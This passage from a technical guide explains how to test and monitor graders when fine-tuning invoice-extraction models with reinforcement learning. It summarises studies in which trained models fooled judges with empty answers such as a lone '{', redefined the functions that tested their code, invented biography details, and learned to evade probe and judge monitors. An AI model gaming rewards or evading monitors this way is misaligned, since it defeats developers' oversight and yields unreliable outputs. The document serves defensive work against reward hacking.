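None of these checks reads the invoice. A model judge can, so it might detect that Harlow Design is the customer. The judge should see the invoice and answer one narrow question per field, such as "Does this invoice name Harlow Design Ltd as the company that issued it?" A single score for the whole record can more easily hide one bad value among three good ones. For a null due date, the developer can ask whether the invoice gives a due date anywhere. This might help with omissions, which are hard for judges to identify when they review a whole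 record.

Judges still miss errors. About 3% of the text records in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues were faulty, even though they had passed a review by Gemini 2.5 Flash for missing fields, wrong types and values that the source didn't support.

OpenAI warns that a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, which it calls "grader hacking". It tests for this by comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts, because a model that has hacked the judge scores well with the judge and badly with the experts. OpenAI also advises developers to give the judge answers whose quality ranking they already know and check that its scores follow that ranking.

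### How models game judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges of reasoning tasks often accepted answers with no content, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". For some combinations of judge and answer, the false-positive rate reached 80%. Judging unlabelled invoices is harder because the judge has only the source to compare with, whereas the judges in the paper had the correct answer.

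Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, examined which of these weaknesses a model learns to use. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, and a judge's verdict was the only reward. The amount of reward that an empty answer can collect depends on what they call its exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

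In the 12 main runs where the model began exploiting the judge, it always started with the pattern that had the highest exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. The model never began exploiting a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in any of the 12.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of how easily it could be exploited. One judge had an accuracy of 0.979 but accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another had an accuracy of 0.933 but accepted "{" on only 13%, and the model exploited it in one of three runs. Larger judges aren't necessarily safer, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5%.

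Empty answers of this kind made up only 19 of 174,760 samples from the original model, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. In three control runs without that fine-tuning, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps.

Extraction may offer less protection, because models already produce nulls and "N/A" routinely. With 256 answers per step, if 2% give the vendor as "N/A" and the judge accepts half of those, the exposure is 2.56 accepted placeholders per step. This is above the threshold of 1.92, though that figure comes from a different task and may not carry over. Even so, filler can be rewarded steadily without being common.

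Blocking each bad pattern as it appears is not a lasting fix. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated a run and repeated the training, exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

Simpler checks can help prevent the model from manipulating the judge. Several of the patterns in these experiments were sentences addressed to the judge, such as a claim that the answer is correct. A string field could hold the same kind of text. If the grader first requires a short value that occurs in the invoice, the model can't write its own message to the judge. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) uses a related idea for quotes. It calculates the reward only after a retrieval step has matched the model's quote to a region of the page, so the reward depends on the passage that the quote leads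 to. The reward also requires a correct answer, so the method still needs labels.

### An error that passes every check

Răduță and colleagues argue that layers of checks let through very few errors because an error has to get past all of them. If four checks each miss 20% of wrong values, and their misses are independent, 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of wrong values get through. They acknowledge that a judge tends to share the blind spots of the model it grades, so they add checks against the source text. But simple checks can also miss the same errors. The table shows four wrong records for the Acme invoice. The checks look up the vendor and currency and test whether the sums are consistent, but no rule covers the labels.

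| Wrong record | Grounding | Consistency | Lookup | Changes with the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks, zeros and no line items | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The same memorised invoice every time | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A new invention each time, with real company names | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The right record, but with the customer as the vendor | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

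The last record passes every check because none of them tests a company's role on the invoice. If one wrong value in ten has this kind of error, at least 10% of wrong values will get through, however many similar checks the developer adds. A rule against names that follow "Bill to:" would catch this error but miss it on an invoice that used "Customer:" instead.

Training can remove the errors that the checks catch and leave the ones that pass, so a check that found most errors before training may find few of those that remain. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* describes the same kind of mistake in scientific data, where eleven correct numbers were stored under the wrong component label.

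Averaging the four results in the table would give the blank record 0.25 for adding up, while multiplying them would give it zero.

### Is it cheaper to label some documents?

Grounding, arithmetic and lookups cost almost nothing to run, though somebody has to write the rules and maintain the lists. Model judges cost money for every answer. Piccioli and colleagues paid about $0.0035 per judgment to extract records with DeepSeek V3, a low-cost model, and estimated that leading models could cost up to twenty times as much. A question about a short invoice should cost less, so these prices give a rough upper limit for each model:

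| Training run | Questions at four per answer | At $0.0035 each | At twenty times that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice tutorial, 800 answers | 3,200 | $11 | $224 |
| A run the size of those by Lyu and colleagues, 76,800 answers | 307,200 | $1,075 | $21,504 |

If a person needs two minutes to write out a four-field record, labelling the tutorial's 200 invoices would take less than seven hours. A cheap judge costs less than the labels for a run that small, but the labels probably cost less for the larger run, because the developer can reuse them for every answer and every later run. Labelling takes longer when it requires experts. Piccioli and colleagues had two tax law specialists annotate 50 judgments, 20 of which both read, to measure the quality of records from 328,605 judgments.

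A small labelled set can also improve the grading of unlabelled documents. *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that converts images of tables into text. Its developers altered correct tables to create wrong versions, trained a judge on the pairs, and used that judge as the reward on documents without labels. For invoices, a developer could create wrong records by swapping the vendor and the customer, which would train the judge on the error that the other checks miss. The judge may still be weak on kinds of errors that its training pairs didn't include.

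*SCRIBES* (2025) uses a language model's extractions from web pages in place of hand-labelled reference answers. The grader can then compare values as usual, but it also rewards the trained model for repeating the language model's mistakes. If the language model often confuses the customer with the vendor, the trained model will learn to do the same.

Even a few reference answers in the training data can help. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 invoices have them, and that a model sometimes puts the customer's name in the vendor field. The grader gives the right and wrong names the same reward on the other 900 invoices, but it rewards only the right name on the 100 with reference answers, so training still pushes the model towards the right vendor.

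## How can one test a grader for these faults before and during training?

A grader is a program, so a developer can run it on hand-written records before any model trains against it. The useful records are ones that should score low, such as a blank record, a set of default values or the answer for a different invoice. These can be written without reading the source, so a grader that scores them well will also reward a model for not reading it.

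### A table of test records

The table shows how three graders score six records for the one-line Acme invoice. The graders are the tutorial's schema-only grader, an additive grader that splits its points equally between validity and value accuracy, and a gated grader. Value comparisons are exact.

| Test record | Schema-only | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An honest attempt with two values misread | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
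| All blank, with 0 for the amount | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defaults: "Unknown", 1970-01-01, 0, "USD" | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Another invoice's answer: "TechSupplies Inc", 2024-01-08, 340, "EUR" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The invoice text in every text field, with 0 for the amount | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A record written without reading the source should score well below an honest attempt. The schema-only grader fails this test because it gives all six records a 1. With the additive grader, the defaults score only 0.125 below an honest attempt that got half the values right. The gated grader doubles that gap to 0.25, and the defaults score above zero only because this invoice is in dollars.

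A looser text comparison can undo the improvement. If the grader accepts any string that contains the reference value, the value accuracy of the record with the pasted invoice text rises from 0 to 0.75. That record then scores 0.875 with the additive grader and 0.75 with the gated one, and beats the honest attempt both times. Developers should therefore rerun the whole table after any change to the grader, even a small one to string comparison.

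A single invoice can also mislead, so it helps to score each of these records against every row of the training data and average the results. A constant record that holds the most common value of each field is the hardest to keep from scoring well. If 80% of invoices are in dollars, 10% come from one vendor, and dates and amounts almost never repeat, this record averages (0.8 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.23. Training can reward reading the invoice only if honest attempts score well above this average. OpenAI similarly advises that a task for reinforcement fine-tuning should be "guess-proof".

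Some benchmark developers already run such tests. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of graded office tasks for AI agents in India, uses three scripted agents that read nothing: one returns an empty answer, one always refuses and one always gives the most common answer. Each should solve at most 25% of tasks. On 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant payment system, the first two solved none and the third solved two. But on a public set of tax tasks, a scripted agent that read everything and then made two mistakes scored 80%, so a grader can reject empty answers and still be too lenient with careless ones.

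Without this kind of test, a grader can give surprisingly high scores to a model that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examines τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests and the grader checks the final state of a database. On some tasks, such as a request to refund a non-refundable ticket, the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An extraction grader has the same weakness on documents where most fields should be blank.

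### Altering the true record

Hand-written filler covers only the faults that the developer has thought of. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automates the search by fuzzing, which means generating many faulty inputs and seeing which ones a program accepts. One test used JSON records that tell software to schedule an event, send an email or run a search. All 500 records in each round were wrong. Ray began with a grader that checked only for the required keys, then added checks one at a time:

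| Check added | Wrong records accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 |
| The tool name is right | 374 |
| The argument values are right | 187 |
| There are no extra keys | 124 |
| No key appears twice | 62 |
| The answer is one JSON object and nothing else | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most false passes. The exact counts matter less because they depend on the mix of errors Ray chose to generate. The duplicate-key check is easy to forget. Python's JSON parser keeps the last value when a key appears twice, so a record with two amounts can pass the grader even though accounting software that keeps the first value would read a different amount.

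Fuzzing can also produce a misleading perfect score. When Ray ran 80 wrong records through the jsonschema library, all 80 were rejected because they failed to parse, so the test never reached the schema rules. A developer should log why each record failed and make sure that most test records are valid JSON with the right types and the wrong values.

A grader that returned 0 for everything would also reject every bad record, so the test set needs correct answers in unfamiliar forms too. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, tests its grader by altering known-correct answers in ways that should keep them valid and in ways that should make them invalid. For the Acme record, reordering the keys or writing 1250 instead of 1250.00 should leave the score at 1, and so should "ACME Corp" if the grader is meant to ignore case. Moving the date by one day or changing the amount to 1,205 should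 lower the score. Blanking one field at a time shows whether the grader ignores any of them. With four equally weighted fields, each blank should lower the score by 0.25, and if the score doesn't change, the grader is ignoring that field.

### Testing on the hosted services

OpenAI provides two endpoints for this, although it is deprecating graders along with the products that use them. The `validate` endpoint checks a grader's definition before a job starts. The `run` endpoint scores one answer, which the developer can write by hand. To test the blank record, the developer sends something like this:

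```python
payload = {
    "grader": grader,
    "item": {"reference": {"vendor": "Acme Corp", "date": "2024-03-15",
                           "amount": 1250.00, "currency": "USD"}},
    "model_sample": '{"vendor": "", "date": "", "amount": 0, "currency": ""}',
}
```

OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference page for the endpoints, lists the reward, the separate scores that went into it, and a set of error flags among the values they return. A Python grader that crashes gives a score of 0. If the date parser fails on an empty string, the table looks fine, but the blank record scored 0 because the grader crashed, not because it detected the missing values. The same crash would give 0 to a correct record for an invoice that has no date. The flag `python_grader_runtime_error` shows whether a 0 came from a crash.

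AWS's *RFT evaluation* recommends trying the grader's Lambda function on developer-written test events before using it on a model. SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, can then run the function over a whole dataset before, during or after training. For Bedrock, AWS suggests starting with 100 to 200 examples to check that the reward function is correct. It also says that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if the untrained model already earns more than 95% of the reward. With a schema-only grader, a score that high may only mean that the grader is too easy.

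Microsoft uses the same form of Python function as OpenAI, so a customer can test the grader on an ordinary computer. Its service fails a training job if the grader raises too many exceptions, which would expose a grader that crashes often but not one that crashes only on blanks. Before it closed its managed service, Fireworks AI told customers to try an evaluator on hand-made good and bad examples and to fix it before training if the scores were wrong. Developers who run their own training loop can put the table of test records in a unit test and rerun it whenever the grader changes.

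### What to measure while the model trains

A grader can pass every test its developer wrote and still have a fault that appears during training. *Gaia2* describes an agent that learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the model judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The benchmark's developers fixed this by adding a style check, but they needed to see the outputs first.

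For extraction, five measurements cover most kinds of filler:

- **Fill rate** is the share of fields in which the model writes something other than a blank, a null or a placeholder.
- **Distinct values** is the number of different values in a field, divided by the number of documents.
- **Value length** is the average number of characters in a text field.
- **Overlap with the source** is the share of values that pass a grounding check.
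- **Held-out value accuracy** is value accuracy on labelled documents that neither the training nor the grader uses.

Each kind of filler leaves a different trace:

| What the model starts to do | Fill rate | Distinct values | Value length | Overlap with the source | Held-out value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves fields blank | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Repeats one memorised record | Steady | Falls | Steady | Falls | Falls |
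| Invents a new record each time | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| Pastes in the invoice text | Steady | Steady | Rises | Steady | Falls |
| Gives the customer as the vendor | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls |

Only the measure in the last column catches every fault, but it requires labels. The other four don't need labels, so a developer can calculate them for every answer in every training step. The developer should calculate them separately for each field, because a model that invents one account number while reading the other 19 fields correctly barely changes the average. The developer also needs a baseline from before training, since some fields should be blank and many invoices share a currency.

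The general measurements on hosted services are coarser. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article, recommends watching the average length of responses and their entropy, a measure of how much the output varies. A sharp drop in entropy to near zero usually means the model has started repeating one response. Neither measurement would reveal a fault confined to one field. Bedrock also stops training by default when validation results stop improving, but with a schema-only grader those results measure only whether the output fits the schema.

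AWS reward functions can return extra figures alongside the reward. Training uses those marked "Reward", while those marked "Metric" are only for reporting. A customer could log the fill rate of each field as a metric, so that the model has no incentive to raise it by inventing values.

The labelled set can be small. With 50 invoices and an accuracy near 90%, the 95% margin of error for one field is about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a collapse in accuracy. With 200 invoices it is about 4 points. The set has to stay separate, because a developer who keeps adjusting the grader until this accuracy looks good is gradually fitting the grader to the set, and needs fresh labels for the final check.

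### When reward rises and accuracy doesn't

A reward that keeps rising while held-out accuracy stalls or falls is a sign of a faulty grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this pattern on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward rose sharply, while the score from a panel of reference judges improved much less and levelled off. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76–82% of verdicts. A stronger grader, with 92% agreement, reduced the gap but did not close it.

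If accuracy among valid records is flat and the fill rate is steady, the model may only be learning the format, as the invoice model may have learned its four field names. More training then brings little benefit but may do no harm. A fall in accuracy among valid records is a reason to stop, even if the overall figure doesn't show it because more records are valid.

Training loss is no substitute for labelled data. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops jobs when their evaluation scores decline. The researchers tested it on workloads in which they set the share of jobs that hacked their reward. A rule that instead stopped jobs when the loss levelled off was right only about 52% of the time, because the loss levels off at a similar point in healthy runs.

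How often one evaluates also matters. In *EvalStop*, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. Even a 5% interval may be too long at the start of a run. It equals 10 steps in a 200-step run, and the maths model rewarded only for its answer tags lost most of its accuracy within 20 steps. Evaluating every few steps at first, then less often, would use the same labels more effectively.

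### Stop, go back, repair, retrain

Once accuracy has started to fall, the developer should stop the job and find the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the decline. That checkpoint will rarely be the one with the highest reward. AWS lets customers stop a job at a checkpoint of their choice. Microsoft automatically pauses a job once it has cost $5,000 and lets the customer deploy the most recent checkpoint, but if the model has drifted, that checkpoint is probably the worst.

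*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the first and last checkpoints can lead a developer to mistake the point where a shortcut becomes obvious for the point where it began. It recommends collecting evidence from three periods: while the shortcut is absent or weak, during its sharp rise, and afterwards, when the model still earns reward for it. For an invoice model, a developer could plot the fill rate and the number of distinct values by step, then read about 20 records from each period.

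The developer can add the new kind of filler from those records to the test table, change the grader until that filler scores poorly, and check that the honest attempts still score well. Retraining should start from the original model or from a checkpoint before the shortcut appeared, because a model that already writes blanks in nearly every sample will rarely produce anything better for the repaired grader to reward.

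The repaired run needs the same monitoring, because the model may find another weakness, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one way of fooling a judge. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on coding problems, found that how often a model cheats before training is not enough to predict when cheating will increase sharply, because the training settings and chance also matter. Sampling more answers per prompt makes the increase happen sooner.

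### Can a second system police the training?

Instead of stopping the run, a developer could use a monitor to check each answer for cheating and penalise any it finds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward. In the coding task, the model could redefine the function that tested its program. In the medical task, it received half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography task, the reward for detail was too high. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

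One kind of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, usually a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, which read the answer. In the coding task, the simplest set-up subtracted a penalty from the reward when either monitor flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the model learned to evade both monitors. With the judge in place, the share of cheating answers that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly less accurate.

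A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues simulated 90% and 70% accurate monitors by flipping correct labels at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Four judges had about the same accuracy on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training.

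Weak penalties did not stop the cheating, while strong ones stopped it more often but also taught the model to evade the monitor. With the strongest penalty, which varied with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them stopped the model from shifting its activations to evade the probe, though it could still cheat in ways the probe had never recognised.

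Without a monitor, the model cheated in all ten runs on the hard coding problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones, so Wong and colleagues recommend easier data or a curriculum. However, *SimHack* found that going from easy prompts to hard ones makes cheating worse, so mixing easy documents in throughout a run is probably safer than putting them first.

The biography task is the closest to extraction. The model wrote a paragraph about a famous person. One language model listed the factual claims in it, and another checked each claim against the start of the person's Wikipedia article. Correctness was the share of claims that the article supported, and detail was the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. A separate judge scored quality. The grader was flawed because it counted detail double.

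| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights, no monitor | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counts double, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Detail counts double, simple judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Detail counts double, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Detail counts double, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

With the flawed reward and no monitor, the number of claims per biography rose from roughly four or five to more than 14, while the number supported went from about one to fewer than two. The model added exact dates, award years and names of institutions, which were often false. The checker saw only part of each article, so it probably marked some true claims as unsupported, but that can't explain why correctness halved.

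The improved judge was a more capable model with a lower threshold for flagging, and the training data included easier subjects. The judge cut the rate of heavily invented biographies by 86 percentage points. The probe barely helped. It had caught 68% of inventions in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

These results apply only partly to extraction. They come from one small model that answered without reasoning first, on tasks whose flaws the researchers already knew. The biography model also had to write from memory, while an extraction model is given the source, so a simple program can catch many inventions that a judge would miss. The flawed reward also gave clearly higher scores for invented detail, whereas a schema-only grader usually scores filler the same as the truth or slightly higher.

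Two of the findings probably carry over. First, evasion learned against one judge also worked on others. The accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. A second judge is therefore a poor replacement for labelled invoices when checking whether a run has gone wrong. Second, combined scores can hide the damage. With all parts weighted equally, the biography model's total score rose from 0.96 to 1.46 while its correctness fell by half, so value accuracy should be plotted separately.

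The table also suggests that fixing the reward helps more than adding a monitor. Correcting the weight on detail raised correctness to 0.49 without a monitor, while correctness reached only 0.32 with the best monitor and the flawed reward. Wong and colleagues also warn that monitoring can't replace careful design of the training task. For an invoice grader, comparing values with reference answers is likely to help more than penalising the filler that a schema-only reward allows.
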